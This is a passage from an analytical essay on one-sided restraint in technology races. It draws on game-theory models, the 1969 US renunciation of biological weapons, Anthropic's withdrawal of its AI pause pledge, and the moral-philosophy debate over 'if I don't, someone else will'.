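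Teams in these races choose once and can't react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise at rate *α* with its own progress and fall at rate *β* with its rival's. The effective hazard, *λ*, is the constant risk that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual risk does.

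Keeping pace with safety research is stable, in the sense that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone, if

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),

and racing is stable if

*λ* ≤ (1 − *g*)*α*.

With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't both keep to the slower pace for good, because either would gain by racing. Above 1, racing is no longer stable, and a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the limits, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

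In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the hazard is 0.9, their formulas give two firms that start level a payoff of 0.345 each if both race and 0.400 each, about 16% more, if both keep pace with safety. A leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then races again, gets 0.340 if the rival never slows, about 1.5% less than if both had raced.

The rival also has to notice when a firm keeps going. If a firm can hide its progress, it can build a longer lead before anyone reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that stop for good, and find that slow detection can leave both racing until disaster strikes. The same happens if each thinks the other is probably the kind of firm that never stops. Faster detection usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can also tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped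 before stopping itself.

These two papers give the best theoretical case that a laboratory's restraint can influence a rival, but they assume two profit-seeking firms that agree on how dangerous the technology is. A firm that thinks there is no danger will race.

### Twenty groups and one release

Often many groups could release the same tool, and it becomes available if only one of them does. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups that all want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is. If each acts on its own judgement, the most optimistic group decides for all of them. For example, many people could have brought rabbits to Australia but had not when Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859, saying they could do little harm.

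If each of *N* groups independently has a chance *p* of releasing a harmful tool, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If 20 groups each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a tool, the chance that at least one does is 87.8%. If one group abstains, it falls to 86.5%. The abstention matters only if that group would have released the tool and none of the other 19 does, which happens 1.35% of the time. To bring the chance below half, 14 of the 20 would have to abstain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that this problem, the unilateralist's curse, may apply to AI, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on human-level AI in 37 countries. Most of them were presumably far from success, but if each of 72 groups had only a 3% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 89%.

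The calculation assumes that the other groups don't react, but even a small reaction would outweigh the direct effect. If one group's abstention makes the other 19 slightly more careful, so that each one's chance falls from 10% to 8%, the total falls to 79.5%. If it makes them slightly bolder and each one's chance rises to 11%, the total rises to 89.1%, which means the abstention has backfired.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any one group can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. If a repair needs all 20 projects to accept it, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is again 87.8%. Any defence that is only as strong as its weakest link carries this risk.

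Their remedy is for groups to give weight to each other's judgement. A group that wants to release something when 19 others have declined should wonder what the others know, and so should a lone project that rejects help everyone else accepts. In one version of their model, a group should act only if its estimate of the benefit is well above zero, and this threshold nearly doubles when the number of groups rises from two to four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse is not inherent in collective action for all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can correct for it, even without talking to each other.

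### Winning a response

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the Cold War arms race. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule where the other can see it, and invites a similar step in return. It always keeps enough weapons to defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first responds firmly but no more than it has to, and then tries again.

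A side risks less by restraining itself in small steps. Suppose full restraint by both sides would be worth 50 to the side that goes first, but that side would lose 10 if it held back completely and the other did not. Full restraint at once is worthwhile only if the other side is more than about 17% likely to follow. A first step a tenth as large risks only 1. If a rival that matches the first step would also match the rest, a chance of about 2% that it matches is enough. Real rivals may match a small step and refuse the larger ones, so 2% is optimistic. Jervis makes a similar argument for dividing one large exchange into a series of small ones, since each side can check what the other did before risking more.

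Osgood's method is much harder to use with a tool that people can copy. A state can withdraw some missiles and later put them back, but a developer that publishes a model's parameters can't recall them. The method suits concessions that the developer can reverse, such as delaying a release or limiting an agent's powers. It also requires an opponent who can reciprocate, which rules out thousands of criminals who don't act together.

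Norms can work even without a direct exchange. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a firm that builds while its rival holds back gets 3 points. If public disapproval takes away 1.5 of those points, the firm is left with 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by also holding back, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Jervis notes that states have at times lost prestige by exploiting others. Bismarck found it harder to win other powers' cooperation after 1871 because they remembered his earlier aggression.

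A refusal can help create a norm against using a tool by showing that a respectable firm can do without it. But disapproval affects only those who care about their reputation, and only if others can find out what they do. A firm that secretly uses a tool for finding software flaws to break into a competitor's network looks the same from outside as one that uses it to fix them.

Restraint may also teach others something. Chatterji, Ghosal and colleagues (2009), in *Unilateral measures and global emissions mitigation*, argue that one country's measures can benefit others, and use a model of learning to connect such measures to global negotiations. A laboratory that showed a safer design working well would make restraint easier for its rivals. A laboratory that gave up money to stop a project would give them evidence that it thought the project dangerous. Rivals would learn neither of these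 things from a laboratory that refused a tool it had never much wanted.

### Who leaves and who stays

Refusing to buy a tool can shrink its market. If 100 customers leave and lower prices attract 40 new ones, the maker still has 60 fewer. But the loss may slow the maker very little if Bowman is right that investors sustain the AI industry. Refusal also changes who the customers are, because the ones who leave are those who cared most about the harm.

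*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) examines this problem for companies that pollute. People who object can exit, by selling their shares or boycotting the products, or use their voice, by voting as shareholders for the company to clean up. People vary in how much weight they give to other people's welfare, and many may give it little or none.

Voice is surprisingly powerful in this model. Suppose a company with 1,000 equal shareholders can spend $1 million to prevent $3 million of damage. Each shareholder would lose $1,000, and society would gain $2 million. Even a shareholder who weighs other people's welfare at only a hundredth of their own values that gain at $20,000 and votes to spend the money. If a majority of investors are even slightly responsible, the company does what is best for society.

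Exit requires much stronger motives than voting. Only people who care enough take part, and selfish investors and customers partly offset their departure by buying the shares and products they give up. If even the most responsible people would not pay for most of the clean-up themselves, nobody exits and no company changes. Exit can also do harm by pushing companies into a clean-up that costs more than the damage it prevents. But if most investors are purely selfish, votes achieve nothing, and exit is the better strategy.

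When people who care about safety leave, they can also turn a majority into a minority. If 52 of 100 equal shareholders care about safety, they can win a vote. If ten of them sell to people who don't care, the remaining 42 lose to 58. An AI laboratory may similarly become less cautious when its most cautious engineers resign, though engineers have influence through arguments and inside knowledge rather than votes. The effect depends on whether anyone was listening to them and on who replaces them.

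Selection also makes the calculation for 20 groups less favourable to abstainers. A group that abstains on principle was probably less likely than the others to release the tool. If its chance was 1%, while the other 19 had a 10% chance each, its abstention lowers the chance that at least one group releases the tool by only about 0.14 percentage points, from 86.6% to 86.5%.

The comparison between exit and voice assumes a binding vote, which few people who refuse AI tools have. A programmer who stops paying for a model loses no say in how its maker runs the company. An engineer who can persuade colleagues to delay a dangerous release, or a large customer whose complaints the maker takes seriously, loses more influence by leaving.

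## One-sided restraint in practice, from biological weapons to AI pause pledges

Governments and companies rarely give up something dangerous on their own, so there are few real cases to compare with the theoretical models. In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its AI models became too capable for its safeguards. It withdrew the promise in 2026, largely because it thought its competitors would continue. At first sight, both cases suggest that unilateral restraint is naive.

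### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would never use them, would destroy its stocks, and would confine its research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

The National Security Council had just spent six months reviewing the subject with every relevant agency and concluded that germ weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had lobbied the White House to give them up, explained why in *CB weapons*, a paper from that period. He accepted that a light bomber spraying anthrax in the right weather could kill a high proportion of the people over hundreds of square miles. But he argued that the nuclear powers could already destroy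 whole populations, and that nuclear weapons were a far better deterrent. Their overriding interest was to keep germ weapons away from everyone else, because these would greatly increase the number of countries able to kill on that scale. He thought that a country encouraged others to build germ weapons merely by possessing them.

In the net-loss formula, *u* was close to zero for the United States because it had a substitute, while *a* was large if American weapons encouraged other countries to follow. Nixon seems to have thought about deterrence in much the same way. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled that when he asked whether to keep a few germ weapons as a deterrent, Nixon answered that the country would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

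Tucker (2002), in *A Farewell to Germs*, traced how the administration reached its decision and examined some of the unintended consequences. He was more sceptical about the public reasons in *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. Secret field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale, so the public claim that they had little military use was misleading. Tucker thought the administration may have made it to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap counter to the American nuclear arsenal. He also pointed out that the government had reason to want good publicity in 1969, when it was under heavy criticism for using toxic herbicides in the Vietnam War.

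Tucker and Meselson can both be right about the weapons' value. Germ weapons could be very deadly and still add almost nothing to the power of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. A country without nuclear weapons would have given up much more by making the same promise.

Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. He promised not to use lethal ones first but kept a stock for retaliation, so his restraint was conditional. Meselson explained the military logic for keeping them, though he thought it open to serious challenge. Soldiers who expect nerve gas have to wear masks and suits that tire and slow them, and if only one side has the gas, only the other side's soldiers need this gear. There was no comparable reason to keep germ weapons.

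### The treaty and the secret programme

Britain appears to have ended its own offensive programme in the late 1950s without announcing it, so its example could hardly influence anyone. In July 1969 it proposed a treaty banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The United States had opposed that idea in 1967 and 1968, and the Soviet Union also opposed it at first. The United States supported a treaty after Nixon's announcement, and the Soviet Union did so in 1971. The two governments then negotiated the final text, removing the British draft's ban on research and its verification provisions. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

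At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to expand its germ weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dated the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and the start of the new programme to about 1972. Soviet scientists would use genetic engineering, then new, to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons than those found in nature. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of Zilinskas's 2012 book with Milton Leitenberg, describes the programme as "by far the largest and most sophisticated" that any nation has undertaken. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it said it had no such weapons. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but later Russian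 officials denied it again.

The Soviet government deceived the other parties to the treaty. It is harder to say whether it exploited American restraint, because that would mean it built more weapons than it would have if the United States had kept its own. The Soviet programme began in about 1928, four decades before Nixon's announcement. Zilinskas attributes its expansion to the geopolitical threats Soviet leaders perceived, the way the country acquired weapons, and the poor state of Soviet biology. Biologists who wanted genetic engineering "played the military card" to get it. None of these reasons depended on American disarmament, and a continuing American programme would have given the biologists a stronger argument.

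Some Soviet scientists thought the American programme was continuing. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before he moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. When the Americans invited Soviet officials to see their converted weapons sites, the officials were dismissive. If Soviet leaders shared these doubts, they were responding to an arms race they thought was still going on. But the leaders' papers remain classified, and Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. Alibek's account is therefore weak evidence of what the Politburo believed.

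Renouncing biological weapons doesn't seem to have left Americans much more exposed. Nobody attacked them with Soviet germ weapons, and they still had their nuclear deterrent. The worst known accident in the Soviet programme happened in Sverdlovsk in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility and killed at least 66 people. The United States' one serious weakness was that it knew too little about the programme. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989. Until then, American researchers could not know which altered strains to prepare for, and a drug that cures natural plague may fail against an engineered strain. Keeping American germ bombs would not have solved this problem, though inspections or better spying might have.

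The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons, and nearly every country has since joined. The Soviet Union hid its programme, which suggests that its leaders expected to face some consequences for breaking the ban openly, although secrecy also had military advantages. The ban did not stop them, and Iraq and South Africa also ran secret programmes in the 1980s. Nobody can know how many more countries would have started programmes without the treaty, or whether the treaty would have failed if Nixon had kept the American biological weapons.

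The claim that the United States lost little through the renunciation has the best support, because it depends mostly on what American officials knew about their own arsenal. The claims that the renunciation invited the Soviet expansion and that it restrained other countries both depend on what foreign governments would have done in the 1970s without it.

### Giving up attack and keeping defence

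Under Nixon's order, the United States stopped making germ weapons but continued to work on vaccines and protective equipment. The order also allowed research into the offensive side of germ warfare where it was needed to work out what defences the country required. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly lets countries keep dangerous germs in types and quantities that they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes.

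People have argued about that line ever since. In the late 1990s a CIA project built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to see how well it worked, and officials disagreed about whether the convention allowed this. Defensive work can also supply attackers. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at the army's main biodefence laboratory had sent them. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

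Still, most of what Nixon gave up was easy to separate from defence, because a vaccine laboratory needs only small samples of anthrax and has no use for a stockpile or aircraft to spray it.

An AI tool that finds software flaws is harder to separate into offensive and defensive uses, because attackers and defenders want the same list of flaws. But its owner can promise what it will do with the list. The US government already has a process for deciding which flaws it will report to software makers and which it will keep for spying or attack. Keeping flaws secret is risky. The WannaCry ransomware spread using an attack tool stolen from the NSA, which had reportedly known about the underlying flaw for years.

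A government that promised to report every software flaw it found would come close to Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. It could keep searching for flaws with the best AI available and would give up only the attacks. This would work better than destroying germs in one respect, because repairing a flaw takes it away from every attacker, at least on computers whose owners install the repair, while burning American anthrax left everyone else's intact. But it would also be harder, because intelligence agencies would lose a source of information that nuclear weapons cannot replace, and outsiders could not tell whether the government was holding some flaws back.

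A software project that rejects AI-made reports gives up defensive help while attackers keep their tools, which is nearly the opposite of what Nixon did. An AI developer that stops training stronger models cannot easily separate offensive uses from defensive ones. It gives up any help the next model would have provided to attackers, but also to defenders and to research on making AI safe.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

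Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of protection against misuse and theft, with stricter levels for models with more dangerous abilities. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

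This promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic said that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024 it could loosen them if another developer was about to reach one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections, but it would then have had to press the US government to act.

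Anthropic dropped the promise itself in February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies would fall too far behind to do useful safety work. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Its argument combines premise 1, that others will build the technology anyway, with premise 3, that nobody would replace the safety work of a company that stopped.

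The new policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic will at least maintain its current protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. It will also publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Stronger measures, such as protecting models from theft by well-equipped states, are now mostly recommendations for the industry.

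An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors. "Highly capable" here roughly means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of a top research team.

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
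| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A single careless competitor near the front can cancel both promises to delay, so this is a weakest-link arrangement. If four competitors are close behind, and each has an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence that its models are safe, all four will do so only 41% of the time. If every developer adopted the same appendix, it would help keep standards high once all of them had reached those standards, but only a developer with a clear lead would have to go first.

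Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong protections for future models, which it could weaken if its competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker protections and will strengthen them only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. This change matters most when nobody knows much about the competitors, because Anthropic then keeps to its default, which is now to carry on with weaker protections. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations in the appendix applies.

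By July, Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times. In April, it added a statement that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

In July the company also narrowed its definition of a highly capable model. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual speed, but AI tools used by AI researchers brought it back to normal. Those tools would have doubled the rate of progress, which would probably have met the April definition. It would not meet the definition in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, because the overall pace had not increased. Anthropic says it made the change to catch the point at which AI starts to improve itself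 at a dramatically increasing speed. But the promises to delay depend on the same definition, so the change could also make them take effect later.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to the second version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. This last condition limits how far OpenAI can relax its requirements, but the limit depends on the competitor. If protection were scored out of 100, a company at 80 could go down to 41 once a rival released a high-risk system with protection at 40.

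### An argument that every developer can use

The argument for dropping the promise is convenient for Anthropic, which would lose customers and investment during a long pause. The argument may still be right, but its convenience is a reason to ask for good evidence, and Anthropic's main evidence is a forecast of what would happen if it paused.

Its competitors can make the same forecast. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. If five developers each say they would stop if the others did, all five carry on, and each can point to the other four as proof that stopping would have been useless. Zvi Mowshowitz worries in his critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that competitors' conduct will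 become a universal excuse for going ahead whatever the risk.

Mowshowitz also collects complaints about trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that the company and its staff used the promise's apparent firmness to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts some of this. He thinks the company and many of its staff, himself included, showed poor judgement in making the early policy sound much more ironclad than it was.

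Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, which he calls unworkable. But he also thinks it should never have published the policy, and that people who break promises should answer for it. That seems fair, and it matters in practice because conditional restraint works only if competitors believe it. In the stag hunt described earlier, a firm will hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. A promise that the rival can rewrite before it becomes hard to keep won't do much to raise that estimate. Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to say that it "intends" to do things rather than that it is "committed" to them.

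Other critics object that Anthropic treats the lack of political support for a slowdown as fixed, when a leading AI company could do a lot to change it. Williams and Freund partly agree. They say that if the problem is that no company can act alone, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does.

### The defence of the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, thinks the old promise was making Anthropic less safe. His main complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is about honesty. If the company had declared a model to be past one of the higher danger thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, at enormous cost, so its staff were under great pressure to find that models had not crossed them. He doesn't think they made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure himself.

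Karnofsky also thinks a pause would have persuaded few people. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with chemical or biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects a long period in which a company can show neither, and thinks anyone who paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm. Meeting the old policy's later requirements, such as protecting models from the best-equipped states, might have required a pause of several years.

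Karnofsky denies that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind would see a pause as an opportunity. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a rival also gains when the other side pauses. He may mean that some competitors would rather carry on even if everyone else agreed to stop with them. If so, no exchange of promises would stop them, and only a law could. He doesn't name these companies, so this claim is hard to check.

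Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's change to its promise to pause, but they came round to it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down any increase in risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered more transparency in return. They prefer the last, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They note that the company hasn't weakened any existing protection, but they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the risk reports, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

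These replies are much stronger against a promise to pause for years than against one to pause for weeks. A company that delays its next model can still sell and study the ones it has, so it doesn't immediately lose its ability to do safety research. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, a company that pauses for one month to fix a known weakness is still ahead. The appendix would require such a pause only if the model was highly capable and the company's lead was clear. Anthropic could have promised short pauses in more situations without giving up much.

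The old promise never led to a pause, so nobody has seen what one would do. There is better evidence about the less burdensome parts of the policy. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version, and that some companies introduced similar filters against help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks, and say these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some of this would probably have happened without Anthropic, since governments and other companies were worried about the same risks. But it suggests that competitors will copy restraint when it is little burden to them, as Anthropic says its own protections were.

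The United States had a substitute for the biological weapons it gave up, and Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge before keeping it required any sacrifice. Neither case shows how a competitor responds when somebody gives up a tool they badly need. Anthropic could still provide some evidence if it were clearly ahead with a highly capable model and delayed it, because outsiders could then see whether its competitors slowed down or hurried to catch up. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic will ever do this, and has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company pauses for a long time at real sacrifice to itself.

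## Does it matter that someone else will do it?

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge because it expected less careful developers to carry on without it. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who hears much the same argument. George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife supports the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that the job will go to someone without scruples who would probably push it along faster.

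If only results matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong. His reasons bear on premise 5, that the claim of the people left exposed outweighs the abstainer's reasons.

### What George would lose

Williams was attacking utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. His argument has four steps:

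1. If only outcomes have value, it makes no difference who brings them about. George is then as responsible for what he fails to prevent, including his rival's work, as for what he does himself. Williams calls this negative responsibility.
2. People can't be happy by pursuing nothing but happiness. They have to care about other things, such as a person, a cause or a career, and they build their lives around some of these commitments. George's opposition to chemical weapons may be one.
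3. Utilitarianism treats George's commitment as one source of satisfaction among everybody's. Whether he may act on it depends on what other people want. He could refuse if his rival were lazy, but has to accept because his rival is keen.
4. George would therefore have to give up what his life is about whenever other people's plans changed the sum. His actions would no longer come from his own convictions, which Williams calls "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

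Williams accepted that it may sometimes be right to do something terrible to prevent something worse. In his other example, a traveller called Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot 20 captives. Their captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it, but denied that this was obvious or that adding up lives was enough to show it.

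The argument doesn't depend on how bad George would feel, either. If taking the job is best overall, a utilitarian will think his distress irrational and give it little or no weight. The argument also doesn't depend on the difference between acting and failing to act, which Williams considered important but too unclear to settle hard cases.

Williams left open why Jim's case differs from George's. One difference he thought might matter is that the people at risk in Jim's case are real and present, rather than hypothetical or somewhere else. A maintainer who rejects an AI-made report is closer to George in this respect, because nobody knows which users attackers will harm, if any. A hospital's security team with intruders already in its network is closer to Jim.

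### Keeping one's hands clean

Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, objected that people like George protect their own moral purity in a way that probably harms others. He compared them to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose guardian angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, saying the onion is hers, and it breaks.

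In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams answered that the charge of self-indulgence is about motives. Self-indulgent people focus on their own generosity and enjoy displaying it, while generous people focus on what somebody needs. Anyone can have this fault, including a utilitarian who abandons a person who depends on him because he likes to see himself as serving the general good. A refusal that leaves others worse off therefore doesn't prove self-indulgence, and a refuser who also loses a lot by refusing is less likely to be self-indulgent.

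Williams denied that integrity is a virtue like generosity, because it supplies no motive of its own. People show integrity by acting on what they care about most, not by trying to preserve their integrity. The thought that evil may come into the world, but "not through me", isn't a motive either. It may express a fear of contamination, pride, or simply the person's reasons against the act.

One maintainer might ban AI-made reports because of how AI companies treat the workers who label their data, then spend evenings reviewing code by hand and warn users about the policy. Another might put a "no AI" badge on the project's site and never think about its users' safety again. Only the second looks self-indulgent, but any flaw that both miss leaves users equally exposed. Williams's answer defends the first maintainer's character, but it doesn't show that the ban is right.

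Glover similarly distinguishes admiring people who refuse on principle from thinking that they decided correctly, and says that we easily slide from one to the other. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would think that Jim had a splendid trait but that it had too much power over him. Williams replied that nobody can have such a trait and also switch it off whenever killing would have better consequences. If we want there to be people with a horror of killing, we have to accept that they will sometimes decide wrongly.

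That is plausible for a man holding a gun, but less so for a software project's written policy, because maintainers have time to think and can add an exception for security reports without changing who they are.

### Small contributions and replaceable ones

Glover's essay begins with a weapons scientist who says "if I don't do it, someone else will". A hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, so few people take the excuse seriously. But anyone who judges acts by their results will find it hard to answer. Glover distinguishes this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

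Glover tests that claim by imagining 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit has taken enough from any villager to be noticed, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, however small. Elections are different, because a candidate who wins by thousands of votes would have won without any one of them.

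In cyber defence, the effects of some refusals add up, while others make no difference if someone else does the work. If 1,000 people each refuse a little help with a repair, and each refusal delays it by 45 seconds, the repair arrives twelve and a half hours late. But once somebody has found and reported a flaw, further searches for the same flaw add nothing, just as extra votes add nothing once a candidate has enough to win.

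Kagan (2011) discusses acts that do harm when enough people perform them, although no single act seems to make a difference. He argues that some of the acts must make a difference, but that people usually don't know which. Suppose an AI company buys another server for every 1,000 new subscribers. Most subscribers change nothing, but each has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering the purchase, so on average each is responsible for a thousandth of a server. Each person who boycotts the company can claim to have prevented only that much.

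One mistake in moral arithmetic that Parfit (1984) described in *Reasons and Persons* is to credit each person with a share of what a group achieves. Suppose 100 miners are trapped underground, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be the fourth, but someone else is ready to take your place, and you could instead save ten other people on your own. Your share of the miners would be 25 lives, which sounds better than ten. But 100 people survive if you join the group, and 110 survive if you save the other ten.

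If someone else will do the work, the case for refusing can be stronger. An engineer who objects to AI might leave AI scanning to an equally able colleague and review by hand code that nobody else would have checked. Users may then be safer than if the engineer had helped with the scanning.

Another mistake is to consider each act only by itself. In Parfit's example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did, but together they killed him. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If two companies sell the same attack tool to the same gang, neither is excused by the other's sale.

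People who abstain can't excuse themselves by saying their choice made no difference, either. If a repair needs approval from two maintainers and both refuse, each can truthfully say that their own refusal changed nothing, but together they blocked the repair.

### Replaceability on both sides

Other people may replace the harm an abstainer declines to contribute to, the protection the abstainer declines to provide, or both. Let *H* be the harm that attackers could do with the abstainer's contribution, and *q* the share of it that others would make possible anyway. Refusing then prevents harm of *H*(1 − *q*), which is the quantity *a* in the net-loss formula. Leaving aside any other gains, the net loss of protection is

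*u*(1 − *r*) − *H*(1 − *q*).

If *u* and *H* are both 100, refusing has these effects:

| | Others would provide 90% of the protection | Others would provide 10% of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Others would supply 90% of the harm | No net effect | Net loss of 80 |
| Others would supply 10% of the harm | Net gain of 80 | No net effect |

The argument against abstaining depends on the harm being easy to replace and the protection being hard to replace, and its supporters have to show this each time. If *q* and *r* are equal, the formula becomes (1 − *r*)(*u* − *H*). Replaceability then affects how much a refusal matters, but not whether it helps or hurts.

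AI suppliers may often be close to that position, unless attackers and defenders differ in how easily they can switch to a rival supplier. The maintainer of a popular library is more likely to cause a net loss by refusing, because users need the maintainer's help and attackers don't.

George's rival would do more harm than George, so *q* is above one, and refusing seems to increase the harm. Glover replies that this leaves out side effects. George could look for research that does some good, which the other applicants might not bother to do. A refusal on principle might slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he could campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job intending to work slowly, he would have to deceive people for years, and might come to despise himself.

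Glover thinks side effects like these normally give good reasons to refuse. But he admits they may not be enough for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, which is roughly how Williams described George.

### Refusing to harm and refusing to protect

George declines to help make weapons, whereas a defender who abstains declines to protect people from them. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. This supports George's refusal, because he would be contributing to harm if he took the job. It supports the defender's refusal only if using the tool would contribute to a wrong and refusing it merely allows harm.

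When people rely on a defender, a refusal that allows harm also fails those people. A passer-by who watches a swimmer drown has allowed a death, but a lifeguard who does the same has also failed someone who may have gone into the water only because a lifeguard was there. A hospital's security officer is like the lifeguard. The officer accepted the job, the hospital probably gave it to nobody else, and patients can't check the network themselves. If the officer rejects the only tool that would have found a flaw, having only allowed the resulting harm is a poor defence.

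The officer can keep their objection and still tell the hospital about it, let a colleague run the scans, or resign with enough notice for the hospital to find a replacement. All of these make it easier for somebody else to provide the protection. Refusing in secret makes that harder, and is much more difficult to justify.

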